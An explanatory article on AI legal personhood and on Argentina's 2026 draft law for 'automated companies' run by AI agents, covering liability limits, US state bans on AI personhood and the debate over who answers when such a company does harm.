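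In a paper quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), the economist Shruti Rajagopalan writes that the law has recognised non-human persons for two thousand years, including Roman associations, Hindu idols and rivers. All of them acted through human officeholders, whom the authorities could find, question, prosecute and replace. AI agents reverse this arrangement, since they can act without legal status and sometimes with no identifiable person behind them. She concludes that personhood is neither necessary nor sufficient, and that the question should be how to enforce the law.

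The American states of Idaho (2022), North Dakota (2023) and Utah (2024) have passed laws that deny legal personhood to AI systems, animals and features of the landscape. These laws might not stop an AI system from running a company, because the company would be the legal person. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would also bar AI systems from serving as company directors or officers.

### Argentina's automated companies

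Argentina's government has sent the Senate a bill that proposes nearly the reverse. In July Harari told El País, as Infobae recounts, that the government had already authorised companies run by non-human entities, although it had only proposed them. He called for laws that deny AI legal personality "for now".

Article 14 of the government's draft *Ley General de Sociedades* (Poder Ejecutivo Nacional, 2026) defines an "automated company" as one that conducts its business through autonomous algorithms or AI agents and needs no human staff for its ordinary operation. Its name must include the word "Automatizada", and it is liable with its own assets for damage its systems cause. MDZ's *Ley de Sociedades* quotes the same wording from the bill as it reached the Senate. The company would be the legal person, and the AI would have no rights or property of its own. But researchers at the University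 of Buenos Aires found that the original text would have let AI agents replace people on the board of directors, according to iProfesional's *El Gobierno propone empresas sin empleados que podrán operar con inteligencia artificial*.

If an automated company with $10,000 in assets did $1 million of damage, its victims could normally collect only the $10,000. The same is true of any limited company. The draft allows a judge to pursue owners or controllers who use a company to break the law or act in bad faith, even without proof that they meant to defraud anyone. But an honest owner whose trading software made a disastrous mistake might lose only what he had put in.

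The government sees this limit as the purpose of the scheme. Its deregulation ministry told La Nación's *Cómo podría cambiar el trabajo en la Argentina* that an AI agent can't take real risks without a structure that has its own assets and limited liability. It hopes to attract automated companies the way Ireland attracted multinationals. If that worked, other countries might feel pressure to offer equally easy terms.

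Harari answered in the Financial Times that it would be hard to deter such companies from breaking the law, because prison means nothing to an AI. Federico Sturzenegger, the minister behind the bill, replied that there was no reason to think AI would be less safe than a human. Ámbito's *Sociedades dirigidas por la Inteligencia Artificial* reports both remarks and quotes the technology entrepreneur Alan Daitch, who called the debate a false one because people would still be responsible in the end. In an ordinary company, the threat of prison matters a great deal to the directors. An automated company could have no human directors, and Rajagopalan thinks the law has always relied on such officeholders. Compulsory insurance, which another specialist suggested to Ámbito, would help to pay victims, but prosecutors would still have no one to question.

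The ruling party seems to have accepted part of this criticism. In August its Senate leader, Patricia Bullrich, announced changes to make humans explicitly responsible for automated companies. The bill was on hold at the end of September, according to Infobae's *El oficialismo hace cuentas en el Senado para destrabar el último lote* (2026), and the ordinary session was due to end on 30 November. The companies regulator has meanwhile introduced other parts of the reform by resolution, but the changes listed in Ámbito's *El Gobierno avanzó con varias de las modificaciones que propuso en junio* don't include companies run by AI.
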